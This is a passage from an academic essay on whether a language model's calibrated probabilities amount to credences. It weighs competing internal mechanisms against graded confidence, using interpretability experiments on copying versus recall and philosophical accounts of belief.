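Within one forward pass, however, mechanisms do not average probabilities. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, explain that each component of the network adds a vector to a running total, and that the step from this total to the logits is approximately linear. Each component therefore in effect adds something to the logit of each token. (The network also rescales the total before the last step, so what a component would do "alone" is slightly idealised.)

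"Summing Up the Facts" examines how Pythia-2.8b, a pretrained model, completes sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some components raised the logits of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others raised the logits of many countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" received both contributions and came out ahead. Components sometimes raised irrelevant answers too, as when one that retrieves an athlete's sport raised "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". These mechanisms mostly reinforced one another on the right answer, and many raised several answers at once, so they are not the competing mechanisms, each committed to one answer, that the objection describes. But they support the claim that contributions add up.

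Adding logits multiplies odds. If the logit of A exceeds that of B by $d$, the odds of A against B are $e^d$. Suppose that Recall adds 5.00 to the logit of A, Fame adds 4.15 to the logit of B, and both logits are otherwise 0. Recall alone would make the odds about 148 to 1 for A, which is a probability of 99.3%. Fame alone would make them about 63 to 1 for B, or 98.4%. Together they give

$$\frac{e^{5.00}}{e^{4.15}}=e^{0.85}\approx 2.34,$$

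and odds of 2.34 to 1 are a probability of 0.70 for A. An average of the two distributions with equal weights would have given A about 0.50.

A network can also give A a probability of 0.70 without any internal conflict, if a single mechanism adds 0.85 to the logit of A and nothing pushes towards B. It seems natural to describe this weak push as a mild preference for A, and much less natural to describe the two strong pushes that way.

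Mixtures and added logits also respond differently when one mechanism's output changes. If Recall added 6.00 instead of 5.00, its probability for A when acting alone would rise only from 99.3% to 99.8%. This would raise the probability of A by 0.003 in a mixture with weight 0.7, but from 0.70 to 0.86 with added logits.

This sensitivity might seem to make the objection far-fetched, since two large numbers have to cancel almost exactly, and by the right amount. But training adjusts precisely this difference. Let $d$ be Recall's contribution to A minus Fame's contribution to B, and let $\sigma(d)=1/(1+e^{-d})$ be the resulting probability of A. If the network can't tell the conflicts apart and Recall is right on 70% of them, the average cross-entropy loss is lowest, as in the earlier cases, when A gets 0.7. Training therefore makes $d$ smaller as long as A gets more than that and larger as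 long as A gets less, until $\sigma(d)=0.7$, which means

$$d=\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx0.85.$$

This loss depends only on the difference between Recall's and Fame's contributions. Contributions of 5.00 and 4.15, of 0.85 and 0, or of 20.00 and 19.15 all give an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. If Recall adds 5.00 and Fame adds nothing, the average is 1.51, because the loss on each wrong answer is about 5. Training could reduce the difference to 0.85 by strengthening Fame or by weakening Recall, and the loss on these questions would be the same either way.

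Other questions might. Suppose there are many questions on which only one mechanism is active, and that Recall is right on 99.3% of its questions and Fame on 98.4%. Training will then favour contributions of about 5.00 and 4.15, since those give the correct probabilities when each mechanism acts alone. Now take 100,000 questions on which both are active, with the same success rates and unrelated errors. Recall is right and Fame wrong on about 1,542 of them, and the reverse holds on about 659. So Recall is right in 70% of the 2,201 conflicts, and the strengths that suit each mechanism separately also produce a calibrated 0.70 when they conflict. (If the errors are related, the match is no longer automatic, and training has to change the strengths or add a correction.)

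This makes the objection much less contrived, but it also helps the other side. When the starting odds are even, multiplying odds is the correct way to combine independent pieces of evidence. A careful person who knew how reliable Recall and Fame were, and saw them disagree, would do the same calculation and be 70% confident in A.

A toy example from Chughtai and colleagues shows that an intermediate probability may have little to do with doubt. A network must output "true" if a number is divisible by 6 and "false" otherwise. One circuit adds 1 to the logit of "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed 1.5 is added to the logit of "false". For the number 12, "true" leads by 0.5 and gets a probability of 0.62. For 8, it trails by 0.5 and gets 0.38. Both circuits are all-or-nothing and always correct, so the 0.62 reflects only the size of the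 contributions. It is also badly calibrated, because every number that gets it is divisible by 6. Training would therefore reduce the loss by scaling up all the contributions. If they were ten times as large, "true" would get 0.993 for 12. On the capitals quiz, training can't push the probability that far, because Recall is wrong in 30% of the conflicts.

### A third option

With two options, the conflict and the weak push produce identical outputs, but with a third option their outputs differ. Suppose the question about Australia also offers C, Lima, with a logit of 0.

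| Contributions to the logits | With A and B only | With A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Recall adds 5.00 to A, Fame adds 4.15 to B | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.70 / 0.30 / 0.005 |
| One mechanism adds 0.85 to A | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.54 / 0.23 / 0.23 |
| One mechanism adds 4.15 to both A and B, another adds 0.85 to A | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.70 / 0.30 / 0.005 |

In the conflict, Canberra and Sydney both receive a large contribution, and Lima gets almost no probability. With only the weak push, Lima gets as much probability as Sydney. It might therefore be possible to detect a conflict by checking whether a model split between two options gives almost no probability to the rest.

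The last row of the table shows why this doesn't work. A mechanism that recognises Australian cities could exclude Lima by raising Canberra and Sydney equally, without favouring either. A weak push towards Canberra then gives the same three probabilities as the conflict. Chughtai and colleagues found mechanisms of roughly this kind in Pythia. After "is in the country of", some components raised many countries without favouring the right one. They also point out that a model needs such a step even in simple sentences. To continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", it has to determine that a name should follow, as well as which name.

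The same holds for any number of options. The softmax receives only the total for each token, and infinitely many combinations of contributions produce the same totals. So researchers can never identify the mechanisms from the output of a single forward pass. They have to intervene inside the network, as they have done in experiments that set one mechanism against another.

The fourth premise relies on an inference to the best explanation. Such an inference can survive the mere possibility of a rival, but here the rival predicts the evidence equally well. The conflict and the mild preference give the same probabilities on the two-option questions, so they also give the same calibration and the same training loss. Calibration therefore can't favour either explanation, and anyone who prefers graded confidence needs a different reason.

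### Forests that vote

A random forest is designed to produce probabilities from decision trees that each commit to one answer. A decision tree classifies a case by applying a series of tests, such as whether a patient is over 60, until it reaches an endpoint with a label. A random forest, which Breiman introduced in *Random Forests* (2001), combines many such trees. Each is grown with some randomness, for instance from a random sample of the training cases or with a random choice of the features it can test. Each tree votes for one label. If 70 of 100 trees vote for A, users commonly read this as a probability of 0.7, even though no individual tree gives that probability.

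Olson and Wyner (2018), in *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities*, call it unprincipled to treat the share of trees voting for a class as its probability, because that share "need not have anything to do with a class probability". If the trees are too similar, nearly all of them vote the same way and the share approaches 0 or 1. A forest can also classify well with poor probabilities, since 251 correct votes out of 500 are enough to classify a case correctly.

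They illustrate this with simulated data in which the true probability of one label is 0.3 for half of the cases and 0.7 for the other half. Each case has 50 features, but only one affects this probability. When each question in a tree could use only one randomly chosen feature, the forest's vote shares clustered towards 0.5. When each question could use the best of 30 randomly chosen features, the vote shares centred on 0.3 and 0.7. Both forests misclassified about 30% of cases, the lowest error rate possible.

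A well-tuned forest gives calibrated probabilities because its trees' votes split in about the same proportions as the labels of similar training cases. Developers often grow each tree until every endpoint contains a single training case, and the tree then votes for that case's label. Different trees match a new case to different training cases, and in a well-tuned forest most of these resemble the new case. If 70% of the similar cases were labelled A, about 70% of the trees vote for A.

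Such probabilities can be well calibrated in practice. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) found that bagged trees, a close relative of random forests, were well calibrated without recalibration, and that forests were among the best methods once recalibrated. *Random Forest Calibration* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2025) found that a well-optimised forest did at least as well as the leading recalibration methods. So the mixture argument describes something that people build and use. But forests also show that committed parts don't guarantee calibration, because something has to make the votes split in the right proportion. In a forest this is the variety of training cases that the trees use, while in a language model it would be the loss, which acts on the combined output.

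### Authors who are certain and disagree

The certainty can also belong to the people who wrote the training text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes an imaginary encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. Each article has one author, who writes what they believe, so an individual article may be coherent even though the encyclopedia contradicts itself. In a small experiment, a network trained on 10,000 artificial documents of this kind had internal states that revealed which type of author had written a document, and it could imitate a particular type when given a suitable opening.

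Suppose 70% of authors are certain that Australia's capital is Canberra and 30% are certain that it is Sydney. Before the text reveals which group the author belongs to, the best prediction gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7, though no author is 70% confident. Once the text reveals the group, the best prediction is close to 0 or 1. The 0.7 is calibrated against the facts only if answers that 70% of authors give are correct 70% of the time, and they may not be.

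A single prediction of 0.7 also doesn't show whether authors disagree. If authors divide 70 to 30 between A and B on every question, two authors answering the same question will both write A with probability 0.49 and will differ with probability 0.42. But if all authors write A on 70% of questions and all write B on the other 30%, and the network can't tell which kind of question it has been given, then both will write A with probability 0.7 and they will never differ. A prediction of 0.7 that a single author will write A is calibrated in both cases.

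*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) uses this difference. It proves that calibrated predictions of pairs of answers are equivalent to second-order calibration, which means calibrated predictions about the response probabilities. In the example, the covariance between the two answers is $0.49-0.7^2=0$ if authors disagree and $0.7-0.7^2=0.21$ if they agree. Asking a model for pairs could therefore help distinguish knowledge that people disagree from ignorance of what they agree on. It would not show whether committed mechanisms inside the network produced either prediction.

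*Transcendence* (2024) argues that sampling at a low temperature works like a majority vote among the experts whose output a model learned from, and that the model can outperform every one of them this way if its most probable choices are better than theirs. If the 0.7 is a share of authors, then lowering the temperature until it rises to 0.84 gives the most common answer more weight than its share of the vote, without making the model surer that Canberra is the capital.

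### People who guess twice

Human answers show a similar pattern. In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked the same people, without warning, for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the benefit was larger after three weeks. The guesses look more like separate draws from a range of values the person finds plausible, because averaging in a second guess should not have helped if the first had already used everything the person knew.

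Someone who answered this way might say "Canberra" seven times out of ten and "Sydney" the other three, without ever showing doubt. Her answers would resemble those of a model sampled at temperature 1. The comparison is limited because Vul and Pashler studied the errors in people's numerical estimates, not calibration. A network also computes its whole distribution in each forward pass, whereas a person's spread of guesses appears only when someone asks her again.

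Most of us would still call this person unsure of the capital, which is a good reason not to conclude too much from the mixture argument. The argument proves that a calibrated output does not require graded confidence in any component. Concluding that the model as a whole has no graded confidence requires the further assumption that a system can have a degree of confidence only if one of its parts does. People are probably a counterexample, since a nerve cell at any moment either fires or does not, yet a person can be 70% sure that it will rain.

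## Experiments on rival mechanisms within one forward pass

A calibrated 0.7 could come from two mechanisms that would each put nearly all the probability on a different answer if it acted alone. To find out whether real networks work this way, researchers have to examine and alter their internal workings. Most of the relevant experiments use prompts that state a falsehood, so the model can either copy the falsehood or recall the truth.

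Measuring how the output divides its probability on each prompt, and what each mechanism would produce without the other, would give evidence about credence. Most of these studies recorded only which answer was more probable. If the true answer is more probable on half of the prompts, the model might be almost evenly split on every prompt, or it might give the true answer 0.99 on half of them and the false answer 0.99 on the rest.

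### Recall against copying

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Each of the 10,000 prompts concerned a fact that the model completed correctly without the false statement. Their main model, GPT-2 small (pretrained, 117 million parameters), gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one on 96% of the prompts. The larger Pythia-6.9B did so on about 70%.

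They used the logit lens to follow the two answers through the network. This method takes either the running total of the components' contributions after an intermediate layer or a single contribution, and converts it into logits as the network's last step would. The logits show which tokens it favours, although the method is less reliable in early layers.

The logits of both answers rose from below 1 in the early layers to about 15 at the end, and the false answer's logit became clearly higher only after the fifth of twelve layers. Most of the difference came from attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words to the position where the network predicts the next one. Several heads pushed strongly towards the false answer. Two others, labelled L10H7 and L11H10 after their layer and number, supplied about 70% of the total push towards the other answer.

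These two heads attend mainly to the false answer in the prompt and lower its logit, instead of raising the logit of the true one. Acting alone, such a head would make "Google" less likely without favouring "Apple" over any other company. The heads therefore suppress copying and are not a mechanism committed to the truth in the sense that the objection to the fourth premise requires, although they look like one at first.

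When Ortu and colleagues switched both heads off, the share of prompts on which the true answer was more probable than the false one fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they instead multiplied each head's attention weight on the false answer by five, the true answer was more probable on about half of the prompts. This changed only two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention weights. Changing three weights in Pythia had a similar result.

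So the heads affect which answer wins. But the study reports average logits and the number of wins, not how the model divides probability between the answers on each prompt. A 50% success rate across prompts doesn't mean that the model splits its probability evenly on any one of them.

### What the replication changed

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) reran these experiments in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* and reproduced most of the results. In GPT-2, multiplying the two attention weights by five raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,032 out of 10,000. Multiplying them by 100 reduced that number to 70, because the model then mostly gave neither answer. Moderate changes to randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect.

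The replication undermined the idea that these heads promote facts. When Campregher and colleagues replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one, strengthening the heads made GPT-2 less likely to give the true answer. It gave that answer less than 90% of the time with the weights multiplied by five, and less than 70% with the weights multiplied by ten. The heads seem to suppress copying from the prompt whether the copied statement is true or false.

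Much of GPT-2's apparent recall may also have been copying. In 62% of its prompts, the true answer was part of the subject's name, as in a prompt about who makes Microsoft Word. With the weights multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts. On the other prompts, it gave the true answer only 23% of the time and neither the true nor the false answer 45% of the time. The gap between the two groups was much smaller in Pythia, which suggests more genuine recall.

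The results also depended on wording. Before any intervention, the model favored the true answer on 22% of prompts when the false statement began with "Consider" and the sentence to complete had the ordinary form, but on only 0.1% when both sentences began with "Many people know". The intervention increased the number of true answers in every combination of sentence forms, but the highest share it reached ranged from 33% to 77% across combinations.

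The same head can even favour different sides on different prompts. One head in Pythia supported the false answer when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language, so its average effect was close to zero. According to *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), two of the four heads that most promoted the context in one kind of conflict promoted memory in another. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) concludes that intervening on a single head may not steer a model robustly. So finding a "recall head" on one set of prompts doesn't show what that head does on a quiz.

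### Steering between copying and recall

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, used a steering vector to change the network's activity. They placed a false answer in a context sentence, which was relevant to the question in some prompts and irrelevant in others. They computed the vector by subtracting the average activity under relevant contexts from the average under irrelevant ones. Adding the vector during a forward pass should make the model treat the context as irrelevant and rely on memory, while subtracting it should make the model copy from the context.

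The experiments used three instruction-tuned models with one or two billion parameters: Gemma2-2B, T5Gemma-2B and OLMo-2-1B. When the context firmly stated a falsehood, the models almost never gave the true answer. On the PopQA question set, steering towards recall raised the share of true answers to as much as 66% for Gemma, about 74% for T5Gemma and 25% for OLMo. Steering the other way made Gemma copy the false answer from a vague context on up to 34% of the questions.

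Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. Inducing copying took a vector one tenth as large, disturbed the text's fluency less, and worked from several positions in the prompt, while inducing recall worked only at the position of the false answer. They don't mean that copying succeeds more often. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, which told the models to copy the answer from the context if they found it there. The researchers acknowledge that these instructions may have shaped the boundary they studied.

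They mostly measured which answer the model gave. For single-token answers, they also tracked the probabilities of both answers from layer to layer, and found that steering at the false answer shifted probability from it to the true one. This is closer to measuring the split, but the published curves for Gemma combine 1,434 questions, so a value of 0.5 could again come from even splits or from near-certainty in different answers on different questions. A steering vector also adds an artificial push, so a successful switch doesn't show what either mechanism would do alone.

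Other work suggests that the network sometimes selects between copying and recall before combining their contributions. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) found a single direction, in one layer of a fine-tuned model, that determines whether the model answers from the context or from its prior knowledge. The same direction also worked in the corresponding base model. According to *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), early attention to the context suppresses later layers that would otherwise promote the remembered fact.

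If early attention largely suppresses recall, copying determines the output because recall contributes little, not because copying outweighs equally strong recall. An intermediate output could then result from partial suppression. In that case, the strength of recall would vary by degree, and it would be wrong to explain the output for these prompts as the result of two fixed influences that nearly cancel.

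### Components that control the spread

An output can also become more or less decisive without any mechanism that favours one of the answers. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several models. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. These neurons add a large vector to the running total in directions that barely affect the logits. The network then rescales the total to a standard size before computing the logits, so the added vector shrinks the rest of the total and brings the logits closer together, much as a higher temperature does.

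Stolfo and colleagues tested GPT-2 on texts in which a 100-token passage appears twice. The model becomes very confident during the second appearance because it can copy from the first. When they kept one entropy neuron from becoming more active during the repetition, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%. The researchers describe the same neuron as hedging in ordinary text, because it slightly increased the loss on correct predictions but prevented very large losses on confident wrong ones.

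So if a model gives an answer a probability of 0.7, an entropy neuron may have lowered it from 0.9. In that case, the 0.7 reflects neither a simple conflict between committed mechanisms nor a weak preference formed by judging the particular answer. Someone who thinks the probabilities are credences could reply that the neuron does part of what we expect from a degree of confidence, since it lowers confidence when confident errors are likely. But the neuron may respond to something as general as repetition in the text, which has little to do with the evidence for a particular fact.

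Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, switched off entropy neurons while models answered prompts that contradicted what they had learned. In Phi-1.5, this changed 0.4% of remembered answers to copied ones, compared with about 0.2% when they switched off random neurons. Where the model had originally given neither the remembered nor the copied answer, 2.5% changed to copying, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. They recorded only which answer the model gave, so they could not detect the probability of an answer falling from 0.9 to 0.7, which is the kind of change these neurons mainly cause.

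Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, did measure the spread of the output, but they did not study mechanisms. They asked models how far they agreed with 12 health claims, on a scale with seven options, and then presented contrary evidence. Their measure of "internal uncertainty" was the entropy of the probabilities over the seven options,

$$\hat H(p)=-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{7}p_i\log_2 p_i}{\log_2 7}.$$

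In Llama-3.3-70B, larger changes in entropy were associated with larger changes of position, but the correlation was only 0.19. In Qwen3.5-9B, that correlation was not significant. Instead, the size of the position changes correlated at 0.18 with the gap between the model's stated confidence and the certainty implied by the entropy. Qi and Lerman don't claim that either relation is causal.

Entropy also cannot reveal a conflict between mechanisms, because it does not depend on which options receive the probability. A model that gives 0.5 each to "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" has the same entropy as one that gives 0.5 each to "neutral" and "somewhat agree", though only the first splits its probability between opposite answers. Even that split could arise without two mechanisms that each strongly favor a different answer.

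### From false statements to ordinary questions

Researchers measure calibration on questions with an answer key, and most conflict prompts don't have a clear one. After "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google", a reader could reasonably continue with "Google" because it fits the redefinition, or with "Apple" because it is true. If a model gave 0.7 to "Google" and 0.3 to "Apple", this might reflect uncertainty about whether to follow the redefinition or the facts, and no uncertainty about who developed the iPhone.

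The experiments also use facts on which conflict is likely to be strong. Ortu and colleagues used only facts that the model completed correctly, and then put a competing answer in the prompt. An ordinary question doesn't include a false answer. If a model gives an answer to such a question a probability of 0.7, the reason may be that its training data contained little about the subject, or contained conflicting claims about it.

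Copying could still affect the answers to ordinary questions. According to *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), some attention heads make tokens from earlier in the prompt more likely, even when nothing in the prompt conflicts with the model's knowledge. A multiple-choice question contains every wrong option, so these heads might raise the probability of several answers at once. How much this contributes to a calibrated split of probability among the options is unknown.

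Chughtai and colleagues studied Pythia-2.8b using prompts that simply ask for facts, which is closer to the ordinary case. They found heads that raise the scores of words connected with the subject, "relation heads" that raise the scores of many words of the requested type, and mixed heads that do both. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, also raised the scores of many words of the requested type.

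Chughtai and colleagues tested whether relation heads depend on the subject by replacing the activity of the most important ones with activity from other prompts. Average performance did not fall, so these heads apparently raise the scores of the same countries whatever the subject is. Most of the mechanisms could not have done the task alone, although some heads mostly raised the score of the correct answer.

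However, this evidence does not extend to questions on which the model is uncertain. The study included only facts for which the correct answer was among the ten tokens with the highest logits, and it usually ranked first. The study measured how much each component added to the logits, not how the model would distribute probability if the other mechanisms were absent. A model's mechanisms might promote the same answer on easy facts but different answers on facts it gets wrong 30% of the time.

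### A test on calibrated questions

A direct test would start with a pretrained model and ordinary two-option questions on which it is calibrated. Researchers would select the questions on which the model gives one answer a probability of about 0.7 and confirm that this answer is right about 70% of the time. They would use some of these questions to look for groups of components that affect the difference between the two answers' logits. On the rest, they would switch off each group in turn and record the model's whole probability distribution for every question.

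Three networks with the same original output would respond differently:

| Contributions to the logits | Original A / B | Without the push towards A | Without the push towards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 to A and 4.15 to B | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.02 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.01 |
| 1.50 to A and 0.65 to B | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.34 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.18 |
| 0.85 to A only | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.50 / 0.50 | No such push |

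If the split resolved into two near-certain answers, as in the first row, calibration would not be evidence of graded confidence in either mechanism. One could still ask whether the balance between them is a credence, but the possibility raised against the fourth premise would have been shown to occur. If the output stayed graded, as in the other two rows, the objection would fail for the mechanisms tested. A defender would still have to show that the mechanisms' graded influence on the output concerns the truth of the answer and not just the likely continuation of the text.

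Repeating the test on easier and harder questions would help. Suppose that Recall, with its rival switched off, gave its answer a probability of 0.95 on easy questions and 0.75 on hard ones, and was right at those rates. Recall itself would then carry a graded and calibrated signal. If it gave 0.99 on both, it would be committed, and any calibration of the combined output would have to come from how the network balances Recall against other mechanisms.

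Researchers could easily create committed mechanisms by how they group components. Suppose twenty components each add 0.25 to the logit of A and twenty others each add about 0.21 to the logit of B. Switching off the second twenty leaves A with a probability of 0.99, although each component has only a small effect. Sorting components by the answer they support on the question at hand can therefore turn many weak influences into two strong opposing groups. To avoid this, researchers should define each group by what its components do together on other questions, such as retrieving the capital of a country.

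They should also avoid judging the result by an average. Suppose that removing the push towards B raises the average probability of A from 0.70 to 0.82. This could happen because every question moved to 0.82, or because about 40% moved to 0.99 while the rest stayed at 0.70. The second possibility is realistic. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that models may process different examples of the same task by different mechanisms, which the usual methods can merge into one.

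Even with well-chosen groups, switching off a component may not reveal what the others were doing before. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was disabled, another layer compensated. Suppose researchers remove the push of 4.15 towards B in the first row of the table, but other components replace three quarters of it. A's probability would then rise only to 0.87, and a conflict between committed mechanisms would look graded. The same study found that late feed-forward layers tend to lower the logit of the most likely token, so opposition to an answer may be a general correction that favours no particular rival.

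Rescaling can cause the opposite error. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes a head in Pythia-160M that supports the right answer, even though setting the head's output to zero can increase that answer's lead. Removing the head makes the running total smaller, and the network's rescaling then enlarges everything that remains. If an intervention doubled the remaining logits, a mild preference of 0.70 would become 0.84 even though no mechanism opposing the answer had been removed. Researchers can check for this by keeping the rescaling factor fixed, as Stolfo and colleagues did in some of their tests.

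Researchers can replace a component's output with its output on another prompt rather than setting it to zero, which may produce activity that the network never encounters. They would also need to test more than one network. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), researchers trained 30 small networks on the same task, and all reached 100% accuracy. They then used such replacements to search each network for the smallest set of units that carried the relevant information. This set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Two equally calibrated language models could likewise differ in whether their mechanisms are committed.

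A limited search found no study that ran this test on calibrated questions. The closest work it found, *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), studies conflicts between facts that a model learned in training, so neither answer has to come from a false statement in the prompt. Its interventions on selected attention heads are meant to switch the model from one learned answer to the other. On the SynWikiBio dataset, one method's success rate ranged from 84% for Qwen3-4B to 99% for OPT-2.7B. Conflicts from real pretraining data were more complicated, and fewer heads seemed to determine the answer. Researchers could test the objection by applying such interventions to questions with a calibrated 70/30 output and recording what happens to both probabilities.

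## Whether a split between mechanisms can be a credence

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, one of a set of questions on which it is calibrated. It gives Canberra 0.7 and Sydney 0.3, and researchers find that these probabilities come from two mechanisms: Recall, which supports only Canberra, and Fame, which supports only Sydney. Neither mechanism has a credence of 0.7 that Canberra is the capital, but the model as a whole might.

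The main reply to the mixture argument is that a network can resemble a hospital committee. Suppose two consultants disagree about a tumour, and each is certain. The chair knows that the first consultant was right in 70% of their past disagreements, so she is 70% confident in the first consultant's diagnosis. Her confidence is sensible, even though neither consultant shares it. Similarly, if the weights on a network's mechanisms track how reliable each one is, the balance between them may be the system's credence, whatever the mechanisms would do alone.

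### What tracking reliability requires

A weight can match a mechanism's reliability without responding to it. For example, a fixed weight of 0.7 on Recall matches Recall's reliability if Recall is right in 70% of the conflicts. The weight did respond to Recall's success rate during training, which produced the match. In a forward pass, however, the network applies 0.7 as a committee might follow an old bylaw that counts the first consultant's opinion for 70%, without anyone needing a view about which consultant is right today.

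A more demanding kind of tracking takes place during the forward pass. Suppose the prompt mentions that most people get this question wrong. Such a remark is more likely if the right answer is the less famous city. Let its probability be 0.8 if Canberra is the capital and 0.2 if Sydney is. By Bayes' rule, someone with a credence of 0.7 in Canberra should then move to

$$\frac{0.7\times0.8}{0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2}\approx0.90.$$

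A network that averages its mechanisms with fixed weights stays at 0.7, because Recall still assigns probability 1 to Canberra and Fame still assigns probability 1 to Sydney. If the balance moves to 0.9 instead, it behaves as a degree of confidence should.

The network can do this without a component that acts as the chair. When mechanisms add logits, a third mechanism that detects the remark can add $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx1.39$ to the logit of Canberra. The difference between the two logits then rises from 0.85 to 2.24, which gives Canberra a probability of 0.90. The network makes the right adjustment even though none of its parts represents how reliable Recall is.

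The reply may also imply that a betting market has credences. Suppose every bettor is certain who will win an election, and the odds reflect how the money is divided between the candidates. If 70% of it is on one candidate, the odds imply a probability of 0.7 that she will win. Such odds could be calibrated over many elections, and they could respond to news because news changes some bettors' minds. Yet few people would say the market is literally 70% confident. Anyone who thinks the network's balance is a credence but the market's odds are not has to name a further difference between them, and which difference matters depends on what a credence is.

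### Credence as a ratio of answers

The simplest account defines a model's credences by its outputs. Hofweber and colleagues propose to ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and look at how it would answer. They call this link between answers and belief the Minimal Assent Connection. Let $as(p)$ be the total probability of all the answers that assent to p, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more", and let $ds(p)$ be the total for all those that dissent. The model's credence in p is then

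$$cr(p)=\frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}.$$

Suppose that, when someone asks whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, a model gives 0.42 to "yes", 0.07 to other forms of assent, 0.18 to "no" and 0.03 to other forms of dissent. The remaining 0.30 goes to answers that do neither, for instance a statement that an AI model cannot address such issues. The formula and two simpler rules give these credences:

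| Rule | Calculation | Credence in Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: the probability of "yes" | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Additive: the probability of all assent | 0.42 + 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Normalised: assent divided by assent plus dissent | 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.21) | 0.70 |

Keeling and Street reject all three of these rules, and Hofweber and colleagues agree with them about the first two. The simple rule favours one word over others with the same meaning. The additive rule still sets the credence too low, because a model gives some probability to answers unrelated to the question (Keeling and Street's examples are "triangle" and "Basingstoke"). Hofweber and colleagues point out that forcing the model to choose between "yes" and "no" to avoid this problem changes either the model or the text it has to continue.

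The disagreement is about the normalised rule. Keeling and Street object that "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure" also express attitudes to the proposition. If the meaning of "yes" makes its probability relevant to the model's credence, the same should be true of "probably". But then the credence depends on both the probability of a word and the degree of confidence that the word expresses. They see no obvious way to combine, for example, a probability of 70% for "yes" with one of 12% for "probably".

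Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out answers that express a degree of confidence, so that they can ask whether a model that writes "I am certain" really has a high credence. They couldn't ask this if the phrase helped to determine the credence. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", and counting only "p" as assent. This works for expressions of certainty but not for expressions of doubt, since someone who answers "probably not" has not flatly denied anything. If a model gives 0.96 to "probably not", 0.03 to "yes" and 0.01 to "no", the formula counts only "yes" and "no" and gives the model a credence of 0.75 in the proposition, which is hard to accept.

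Keeling and Street also note that a model may give different probabilities when someone rewords the question, for example from "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" to "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?". Hofweber and colleagues fix the wording, but any choice of wording seems arbitrary. Averaging over many wordings might help, although Keeling and Street say we would need an independent reason to think the average reveals a credence.

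A conflict between strong mechanisms can make this problem worse. If a new wording makes Recall's push 20% stronger, the probability of Canberra rises from 0.70 to 0.86 in the network with the conflict, but only to 0.73 in a network with a single push of 0.85. On the output account, both networks have a credence of 0.70 under the first wording, though the credence in the network with the conflict is much more fragile.

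The formula covers only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief. It fails for a model that can lie, meaning one that can answer contrary to what it believes. Explaining such lies would require an account of belief that does not depend on the model's text. Hofweber and colleagues don't offer one, and they think it is unclear whether one is possible.

On the output account, it doesn't matter what causes a split. A conflict between Recall and Fame gives the model the same credence as a mild push towards Canberra if both produce the same answers. Even contradictory answers would not show that the model lacks credences, because Hofweber and colleagues treat the requirement that assent to "not p" equal dissent from p as a norm of rationality, not as part of what a credence is. A model with a credence of 0.7 that Canberra is the capital and 0.6 that it isn't would have irrational credences,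 but it would still have credences. An unresolved conflict is therefore at worst a kind of incoherence, and the formula doesn't distinguish it from a credence.

This account makes the system-level reply easy to defend, but it also makes calibration irrelevant to whether a model has credences, because the formula assigns credences to badly calibrated models as well as to well calibrated ones.

Hofweber and colleagues' account contains some tension, because they also say that a higher credence is harder to give up in light of new evidence. How easily new evidence changes a model's answer depends partly on what produced the answer. A sentence warning that the best-known city is not always the capital might suppress Fame and raise Canberra from 0.70 to 0.99. The network with only a mild push towards Canberra would have no opposing mechanism to suppress. People's credences differ in a similar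 way, since someone can be 70% sure because of one vague memory or because two confident witnesses disagree. But if resistance to evidence is part of what makes a number a credence, the number cannot be defined by the answers to one question.

### A state inside the network

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look inside the model for beliefs, meaning states that mark a sentence as true or false, or assign it some level of confidence, and that the model combines with other information to work out its output. They look there for practical reasons. We can test whether a person thinks P more likely than Q by letting her choose between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. A language model can't receive the dollar and might not care about it. But researchers can read and alter every number in the network, which they can't do with a brain.

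They propose four criteria, each a matter of degree. The first is accuracy. On questions whose answers we expect the model to know, a credence-like state should do well on a proper score such as the Brier score. Accuracy matters because attributing beliefs to a model is worthwhile only if true beliefs help explain its success.

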